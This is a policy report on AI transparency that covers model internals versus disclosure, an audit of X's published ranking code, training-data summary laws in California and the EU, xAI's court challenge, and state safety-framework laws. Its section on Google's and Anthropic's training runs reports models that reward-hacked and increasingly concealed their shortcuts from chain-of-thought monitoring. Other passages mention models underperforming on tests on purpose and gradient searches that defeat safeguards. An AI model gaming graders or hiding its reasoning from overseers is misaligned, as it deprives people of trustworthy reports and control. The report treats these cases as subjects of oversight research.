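Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027. Meanwhile, the binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting: California, New York and Illinois.

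## Separating disclosure from the model's internals

American bills and state laws require developers to disclose facts about their models, such as what data they were trained on and how they performed in tests, but not the models themselves. Representative Don Beyer, a lead sponsor of H.R. 8094, told Bloomberg Government that it would be unfair to make companies give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math", but that the public can have some insight into how they train and test their systems.

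Beyer's secret sauce is roughly what engineers call model internals: a model's weights, architecture, source code and computations. Facts about a model concern its data, its tests, the decisions people made about it and what happens when people use it. A company can publish everything in one category and still leave outsiders ignorant of the other.

### What each part of a model would tell an outsider

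Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can test it as often as they like, or fine-tune it to bring out abilities that the developer trained it not to display. But they can't tell from reading the weights directly which training example or decision produced any of them.

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and whether all or only part of the network processes each token. An engineer could use it to estimate what the model costs to run, but could learn almost nothing from it about whether the model gives good medical advice.

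The source code for a language model includes one program that trains the model and another that runs it. A product such as a chatbot adds more, including filters that block certain questions and software that searches the web. In ordinary software, the code contains the rule the program follows, but a language model's rule is in its weights.

Interpretability research tries to identify that rule. Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering a question, and look for patterns that match something a person would recognise. They can then change a pattern and see whether the answer changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such tools give stronger assurance about a model's knowledge and capabilities than questioning it from outside, and produce more accurate explanations. A company can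 also disclose interpretability findings without releasing the model's weights, but outsiders then cannot repeat the work.

Casper and colleagues classify outside auditors' access by what it lets them do. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a system and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly, and attackers use them to find prompts that defeat a safeguard. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's methods, code, documentation, data and internal test results. In their comparison of audit techniques, even full white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the training data or the developer's methods.

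*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but it also says that an auditor with this access typically does not see the training data.

### One dangerous answer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give a feverish child. The syrup comes in two strengths, but the chatbot gives the correct volume for the weaker one without mentioning the other. The parent has the stronger syrup and gives the child about twice the intended dose. Afterwards the family, a doctor and a regulator all have questions, most of which are not about the model's internals.

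| Question | Information that would answer it | Would the weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company test for this? | Test questions and results on medicine doses, including the failures | No. Outsiders could run new tests but not learn which ones the company ran |
| What data did the model learn from? | The sources, and how the company chose and filtered them | Barely. A model can sometimes repeat fragments of its training text |
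| Why did it give this answer? | The saved conversation, the model version, the company's standing instructions and any web pages the chatbot looked up | Partly, if investigators also have the saved conversation |
| Who approved the release, and what did they know? | The approval record and the risk assessment behind it | No |
| Has it happened to other families? | Complaints and usage records | No |

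Testing a model directly, using its weights, could reveal failures that the company's own report misses. If a company's model answered 490 of 500 dosing questions correctly, the company could truthfully report 98 per cent accuracy. But if none of those questions involved a medicine sold in two strengths, that figure wouldn't help the parent. An outsider with the weights could give the model the parent's exact question a thousand times and count the errors. That count would show how often the model fails, but not whether anyone at the company knew. This matters because a regulator would treat a company that never thought of the problem differently from one that saw it and released the model anyway.

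Records can often explain why the chatbot gave this answer, without anyone examining the model's internals. The company may have instructed the chatbot to keep replies short, so it left out a follow-up question to the parent about the label. Or the chatbot may have copied the dose from a web page about the weaker syrup. The saved conversation and settings would show within an afternoon whether either happened. An outsider who can only type questions would struggle to find out because, as Casper and colleagues point out, black-box access does not let an auditor study a product's filters separately from the model. Researchers have little reason to examine the model's activations unless the records turn up nothing, and even then they may find only part of the cause.

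So releasing the weights would leave most of the table blank, which is how Meta could score low on a transparency index despite publishing the weights of its models. A developer can also disclose a lot about a model without revealing its weights. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does this in more than 90 pages. It covers tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, and considers whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

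### What X's published code leaves out

Source code is the part of the internals that people most often ask to see. In March 2023, the social network X, then called Twitter, released much of the code behind its recommendations, and it made a major update in 2025. No law required this. X's owner, Elon Musk, said that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

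Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, tested how far that is true of the 2025 version. The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end, so they started with the timeline that a user sees and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. They could trace some decisions entirely within the release, but in 13 places they reached a "dead-end", where working code depends on a model, list, service or setting that X has not published.

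They graded each component by how much an outsider can inspect:

- Class I: the code and its settings are both there. One example is a rule that drops any post more than 48 hours old from the main ranking.
- Class II: the code is there, but X sets the values elsewhere.
- Class III: the code sends a request to an outside service and gets a result back, and the service is missing.
- Class IV: only a name appears.

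The components that decide which posts people see, and in what order, are mostly in the last two classes. Ranking shows why this matters. For each post, a model that X has not released predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The code then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

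X's staff choose these settings, unlike the weights inside a model, which are learned. The release includes 30 of them, each with a default value of zero. Every post would score zero with those defaults, so X must be using different values.

X's published code doesn't show whether X favours posts that people like or posts that they reply to, because the code is the same whatever weight each reaction gets. For example, one post might have a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while another has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 against 0.07. After the 2023 release, the researcher Solomon Messing reported from accompanying documents that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With that weighting, the second post ranks higher, with a score of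 0.85 against 0.37.

The 2025 update also brought in Grok, X's language model, to label posts as spam, violent or low quality. The release includes the filters that act on some of these labels, switched off by default, but omits the prompts, the model and the definitions, so outsiders can't find out what makes a post "low quality". Another label gives a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses it only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the code can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user saw, and outsiders can't tell what other systems do with those logs.

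Published code can also mislead, because it may include parts that the product no longer uses. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which people can buy, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025, X had removed those boosts or left them in code that no longer ran, although the ranking model still takes the checkmark into account in some unknown way. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in such abandoned code. If they had not checked which parts the product still uses, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had dropped.

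Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public version has had two substantive updates since its first release. X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026, which the audit does not cover.

The release is still useful, because without it nobody would have known to ask about the political labels or the internal list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into people's timelines. Bekavac and Mayer mostly want further information: the settings X really uses, a list of which code is live, and the prompts, training aims and error rates for Grok's labels. They do not ask for Grok's weights. Even with the weights, an auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label, so only the stored label would show which one the post received at the time.

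### What Google disclosed about a training run

A company can reveal something important about a model without showing any part of the model itself. In October 2026, for example, Google described a small training run that had an unwelcome side effect.

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often decides whether a model earns its reward. Models sometimes learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model might alter a test so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch reward hacking, which models often mention openly.

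*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon on a training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so that training put direct pressure on what the model wrote there. Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, but words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who judged the run by the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

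Google also did a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is decent evidence that showing the reasoning to the grader caused the change. However, the run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't measure how often Gemini itself hides a shortcut.

The account contains no weights, architecture or code, but it is relevant to the parent's case. If a company used the chatbot's written reasoning to explain the paracetamol answer, a regulator would need to know whether the model had ever been penalised in training for what it wrote in its reasoning. The weights would not show this. A researcher could measure how often the model conceals something, but only the developer's records show how it was trained.

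Anthropic has disclosed that something similar happened by accident in its own training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning), Anthropic reported that a technical fault had exposed about 8 per cent of its Claude Mythos model's reasoning to the reward system. The fault went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood, a safety research group, used this information to argue that Anthropic's development process was inadequate. Inspecting the finished models would not have supported that criticism as well.

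### Why companies keep internals back

ITI, the technology trade body, warns that requiring companies to disclose source code could expose trade secrets, create security risks and help people manipulate AI systems. The strength of this argument depends on what companies would have to disclose.

Trade secrecy is a strong reason to protect weights, because a competitor with a copy has the finished product without having paid for the training. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stronger forms of access bring an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Detailed training methods are sensitive for the same reason, so the insight Beyer permits into "how they're being trained" also needs a limit. It is much harder to call the name of the executive who approved a release, or the fact that a model failed a dosing test, a trade secret, because rivals could not build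 anything with such facts, even if the company found them embarrassing.

The security argument is also strongest for weights. Someone who steals them can fine-tune away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The argument is less clear-cut for source code, because attackers can search it for flaws but so can everyone else. Plenty of security software is open source for that reason.

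One worry about disclosure is gaming, where people who know a rule work around it. If a filter removes every post with a spam score above 0.8, spammers who can see the filter and its threshold can rewrite a post until it scores 0.79. Bekavac and Mayer accept that X has grounds to keep some moderation rules private. Test results can be gamed as well as internals, and the developer may be the one gaming them. Auditors therefore need to keep some information private too, because, as Casper and colleagues note, a developer who knows an auditor's questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

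ITI adds that source code would not explain how a system reached a decision, and the X audit largely supports this. This is a weak argument for secrecy, though, because the gaps in X's code are a reason to ask for the settings, prompts and stored outputs as well.

### The case that secrecy goes too far

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) make the strongest criticism in *Reclaiming transparency*, which discusses the draft of the EU's AI Act. They argue that policymakers had quietly changed what transparency means, so that an organisation could keep its documents and explain what is in them instead of releasing them for outsiders to read. The company then decides what the public learns, and nobody checks whether the explanation is accurate. Once people accept explanations as transparency, keeping the documents secret starts to seem normal.

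They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of what can follow. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people from migrant backgrounds, and wrongly accused families went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials said that they could not access the algorithm's inputs either.

This criticism applies to more than the model's internals, because a company's summary of its safety tests is also an account that the company wrote about itself. But companies need not publish weights to address it. In the paracetamol case, the original test results and the memo approving the release, neither of which is part of the model, would provide transparency in the older sense.

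Auditors also want more access because some faults are nearly impossible to find from outside. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's point is fair for common errors, since asking a chatbot a thousand dosing questions is more useful than reading its code, but rare errors are much harder to find this way. If a chatbot goes badly wrong on one question in a million, a tester who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure, yet a service that answers 100 million questions a day would produce about 100 of them daily. A tester with access to the model's gradients can use them to search for such failures rather than relying on random questions.

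*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit requires. Its main reason is that answers from the live system are sure to reflect how that system behaves, whereas code may differ from what the company runs, as the X audit found. An auditor with a choice would want access to both the live system and the code.

### Giving access without publishing

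Most arguments for secrecy are arguments against public disclosure. They are much weaker against showing the material to a regulator or to a researcher bound by confidentiality, and most workable proposals are based on this distinction.

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor works through an interface that makes it impossible to copy the model's weights. By their comparison, the auditor can still run every analysis that full white-box access allows, including fine-tuning and interpretability work. They also suggest having auditors work on site in secure rooms, under legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries. After the paracetamol case, an investigator could use such an interface to look for similar errors with other medicines, but would also need the company's records, because the interface would not show the test history or approval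 memo.

Europe's Digital Services Act uses a form of graded access for platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users. The public gets a plain-language explanation of the main factors behind recommendations. Regulators can demand that a platform explain its system's design and logic. Under formal controls, vetted researchers can obtain the non-public data they need to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections or public health. The dead-ends that Bekavac and Mayer found show what information to request this way.

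ITI does not rule out access to source code, but it asks that each request state who needs the code and why. This seems reasonable, and would stop anyone from using requests to look for secrets. Its other condition, that transparency duties apply only after a product is in use, is harder to accept, because an inspector who could look only after release could not have prevented the overdose, even if they could explain it afterwards.

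When an auditor's access is confidential, outside readers cannot check the findings and may not know how much the company let the auditor see. Finding no problems after a week of querying the model is much weaker evidence than finding none after a month with the weights and the test records. Casper and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A company could publish both without revealing confidential information.

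A right of access also needs enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including one concerning researchers' access to data. It is still unsettled whether researchers can use the Act to obtain source code. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the provision on vetted researchers neither mentions source code nor excludes it.

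## Describing the training data

California and the European Union both require AI developers to publish a summary of their models' training data, but let them keep the data itself private. Businesses might use a summary to choose a model, and researchers might use it to look for sources of bias. Authors and artists want to know whether a company trained on their work without permission.

### California's twelve topics

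California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content) that are available to Californians, free or paid, and were released or substantially modified by the developer since the start of 2022. Unlike SB 53, the law has no threshold for compute or revenue. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, explain that it applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model. The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence.

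Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their own websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law blog, reproduces the twelve topics it has to cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a general range will do
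4. the types of data points
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. the period of collection, and whether it is continuing
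11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which AI models generate

Five of these topics require only a yes or no answer, so a company that trained on every novel in print could truthfully give the same answer about copyrighted material as a company that trained on one magazine article.

The bill originally required "a description" of the data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this became "a high-level summary" after opponents objected that the bill was vague and did too little to protect trade secrets. Later amendments allowed ranges instead of exact figures and narrowed the law from AI in general to generative AI.

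### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including providers of open-source models, to fill in a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the form into three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the amount of text, images, audio and video in the training data in very broad ranges, the middle one for text being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The second lists the sources of the data. In the third, the provider describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content.

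The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

- Public datasets: the company names each "large" one, meaning one that makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type it used. It describes the rest in general terms.
- Web pages it scraped: it names the top 10 per cent of internet domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies name the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
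- Data licensed from copyright holders: it says only that it has such licences and what type of content they cover.
- Other private datasets: it names the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them.
- User data: it says whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other products.
- Synthetic data: it names any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and describes any others.

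Under these thresholds, the summary could easily fail to reveal that the novelist's book was used. Say the developer used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, including a pirated collection of 200,000 books. At 130,000 tokens per book, the collection comes to 26 billion tokens, or 0.26 per cent of the total. The developer would have to name it only if it exceeded 300 billion tokens, or about 2.3 million books. If the developer had scraped the novel from a website instead, the summary would name the site only if it ranked in the top tenth. If the publisher had licensed the book, the summary would show only that the developer had licensed some text, not from whom. The Commission asks for so little about licensed data because, it reasons, copyright holders already know about their own contracts. The publisher that signed the deal does know about it, but the author may not.

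The European form is still more useful than California's list because it gives the names of datasets and websites in a fixed order, so readers can compare companies. California doesn't let developers leave out a dataset's source because the dataset is small, but it also doesn't specify how precisely they must identify the source.

### Lists of individual works

Neither law requires a company to list the works it used. The Commission considers that a work-by-work list would go beyond the "summary" in the Act. It recommends that companies tell copyright holders, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular website, but companies can refuse.

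California's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), introduced by Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan, deals specifically with copyrighted material in training data. In the US Senate, the TRAIN Act of July 2025 would require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted work, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Such rules remain rare. In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) examined 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents and found none that created a general duty to acknowledge to authors that their works were used in training.

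An itemised list would answer the novelist's question directly, but a complete one is hardly feasible. Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, so the list would have to include blog posts, product reviews and holiday photographs, most of which have no title or known owner. A list of only books, films and recorded music would be much more practical, since publishers already catalogue them.

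Somebody would still have to check a description of the training data. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. The judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

### What each level of disclosure would tell the novelist

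Shen and colleagues at Stanford University sort data disclosures into two levels. At the first, a company describes its data and how it got them. At the second, outsiders get some form of access to the data.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the novelist could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data, such as sources, size and cleaning | Whether the company trained on copyrighted books at all |
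| 1b | A description of the supply chain, such as licences, vendors, consent and the people who labelled the data | Whether the company bought, licensed or simply copied its books |
| 2a | Yes-or-no answers about a particular document | Whether the novel was in the data |
| 2b | Samples of the data | What the book data looked like, but rarely whether one book was there |
| 2c | All the data | Which editions and excerpts the company used, and how many copies |

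AB 2013 and the European template are almost entirely at level 1. The novelist needs level 2a, but Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires it.

Information about the supply chain also matters, because an author's legal claim can depend on where the copy came from. Kochetkov contrasts two American rulings from 2025 on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. In a case against Anthropic, a court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. Another court rejected the fair use defence in a case that the publisher Thomson Reuters brought against Ross Intelligence. A novelist who learns only that a company trained on her book would therefore still have to find out where the company got it.

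A small random sample of the training data is unlikely to show whether the data include a particular book. If a company released a random 1 per cent of its documents, a book that appeared once would have a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, and one that appeared five times would have about a 5 per cent chance. Samples are better for judging whether the data represent a population fairly, because a large random sample resembles the full dataset.

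Even a service that only reports whether a book is in the training data has to define what counts as the book. A search for an exact run of words would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a badly scanned copy, but it would match a review that quoted the passage. A looser search would find more real copies but also more false matches. Shen and colleagues warn that a company could exploit a narrow definition to keep using a text while truthfully reporting no match.

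### Why the finished model cannot settle the question

Without access to the training data, the novelist might give the chatbot the book's first paragraph and ask it to continue. If the chatbot fails, that proves very little, because a model can retain a text from training without reproducing it on request. Even researchers who try to extract training data recover only some of it.

Success is better evidence but not proof, because the model may have learned a well-known passage from reviews or fan sites. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word although the training data contained none of the word sequences that a standard search would look for. The models apparently pieced the text together from overlapping fragments.

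Researchers can test whether a company trained a language model on a particular novel. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text it trained on. Researchers can use these probabilities to score the novel and compare it with similar texts that the model cannot have seen, such as books written after training ended. A clearly higher score for the novel suggests that the company used it, though a predictable style can also raise the score.

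The researcher needs a particular text to run this test. The test may help confirm that a company used the data it disclosed. Omissions from the disclosure usually matter most to an author, but the test is a very poor way to find them because nobody knows which texts to check.

Many statements in a summary cannot be checked by examining the model. Nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, what the company paid the workers who labelled it, or when the company first used a dataset. To check those claims, a regulator would need the company's files, or a complaint from a worker or supplier who knew the summary was false.

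Shen and colleagues suggest several lines of research that might help. A publisher could plant a unique, invented sentence in an online edition and later test whether a new model assigns it a suspiciously high probability. This works only for future models, and a developer that spots the sentence can delete it. A developer could also record a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove mathematically that it trained on nothing else, which would prevent it from substituting a cleaner dataset for inspection. But changing one comma changes the fingerprint, so this method cannot find near-copies of a book.

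### Three gaps between disclosure and its aims

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps that weaken data transparency laws. One of these, the specification gap, is the difference between what a law aims to do and what it requires. Supporters of AB 2013 hoped it would help consumers choose products, reduce bias, and ease problems with privacy and copyright. A general description of the data gives a careful buyer some useful information, but individuals can't learn from it whether a company used their book or their medical history. Even full access to the data wouldn't be enough to judge whether a model is biased. A developer can offset unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight in training, and a model trained on representative data can still be biased. Legislators whose main concern is bias would do better to require tests of the finished model.

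The enforcement gap is the gap between a rule and what happens to companies that break it. Advocates of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues use the comparison as a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture still stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Rival companies did much of the policing. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims.

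The comparison with food labels probably makes AI disclosure look easier to verify than it is. FDA scientists can buy a packet of food and measure the vitamins in it, but a regulator with a finished model has no equivalent test for most of what is in a training data summary.

AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted a missing summary as one violation, that would be a trivial sum for a large developer. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, not from the training itself, and could seek only restitution or an order to comply. An honest summary could also help copyright owners sue for far more, so Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally choose to break the disclosure law. Popular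 AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

The EU's penalties are far larger, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission could not enforce the duty to publish summaries until 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The Commission's AI Office will check whether a company has filled in the form properly, but will not check for specific works.

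Early compliance was poor in Europe. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found against 242 criteria. The best, for the Swiss public-interest model Apertus, scored 93 per cent for transparency. The worst, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33 per cent and may not have been intended as an official summary. Its answer to a question about the use of public data was that Microsoft follows the relevant laws on personal information. The four clearly labelled summaries all came from small or open developers, so the template is evidently workable. The grades measure how well a document answers the template's questions, not whether the answers are true, which is much harder to assess.

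Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted brief documents under California's AB 2013. OpenAI lists broad groups such as public data, partners' data and users' data. Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, saying that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic wrote the most detailed document and tried to cover every required topic. None of the documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to help outsiders press for better practices.

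The last of the three, the impact gap, is between disclosure and changed conduct. Disclosure changes conduct only if readers understand it, have an alternative product to switch to, and put enough pressure on the company that it improves its practices and not just its wording. All three conditions are doubtful for training data. Few consumers could understand a full account of a dataset, and most large models learn from much the same web pages, so a reader who disapproves may have no better product to switch to.

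Food labels show how companies can comply without improving anything. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it, because a company faces less risk from declaring too much than too little. Google's "may include" similarly protects the company whatever the data contain and gives the novelist no information. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else. They also want a standard format, a single agency in charge that has enough money to act, and penalties proportionate to the violation.

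### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a brief disclosure and said that the disclosure revealed no trade secrets but full compliance would. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

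One of xAI's claims rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. On appeal, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for an obscure archive that rivals had not thought of using, but not for the public web pages that every large developer collects.

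The compelled-speech claim is stronger. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts often subject laws that do so to "strict scrutiny", which few survive. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, where a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Judge Bernal thought that AB 2013 probably belonged in this category because it gives customers information about a product. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use such information, but also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use. xAI weakened its third claim, that the law is too vague, by using the supposedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

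xAI argues on appeal that California offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", and that this is not enough to justify the law (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026)). The state replies that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting a relaxed standard for laws that provide accurate information about products. AI researchers also backed the state, arguing that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)).

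California's two defences are in tension. It answers the trade-secret claim by stressing that the summaries are only high-level, but to answer the speech claim it has to show that they are detailed enough to be useful. The vague documents that companies have posted so far make the second argument harder. The state could reply that companies chose to be vague and the law requires more, but then it would have to explain how much more. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

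The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The lower court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still comply with AB 2013. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country.

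Two publishers and a group of authors have filed three suits alleging that the companies behind Grok pirated their books for training, as Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports. A lawsuit is an expensive way to find out whether a company trained on a particular book, but it can reveal more than a summary of the training data. In an earlier case against OpenAI, a federal court let copyright owners inspect the training data itself.

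## Publishing a safety framework and a report with each model

A summary of training data covers only what went into a model. Frontier developers describe what the finished model can do, and how they will respond if it turns out to be dangerous, in two other documents. In a safety framework, a company explains in advance how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In a release report, published with a particular model, it gives the results of those assessments. Readers need the framework to know what should follow from the results. For example, if a report shows that a model broke into 13 of 20 test networks, readers need to know whether the company had promised to hold back any model that broke into 10 or more.

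### What California requires in a framework

Companies began writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and many developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI.

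California's SB 53 turned the practice into a legal duty for large frontier developers on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, requires each of them to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
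2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new release report
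7. protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry all this out
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that told a thousand families the wrong dose of paracetamol would fall outside this definition, however many children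 it harmed, because the mistakes would be separate incidents and none would involve any of these acts.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for any of the ten topics. For example, a company has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but it doesn't have to hire an outside assessor. Nothing in the text seems to rule out a description as poor as "We consult independent experts where appropriate."

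METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, explains that the commitments in a framework are legally binding and that California can fine a company for breaking them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law lets companies write their own commitments because companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. How strictly a framework binds a company therefore depends on how the company words it.

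### New York, Illinois and the European Union

John Bailey, who compares the three state laws in a report for the American Enterprise Institute, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. The laws share much of their wording. According to Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to METR, requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does.

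Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A version of the bill from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. It also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare many models at once. The law takes effect in January 2027, but companies have until January 2028 to publish a framework. From then on, they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed it, which neither of the other states requires.

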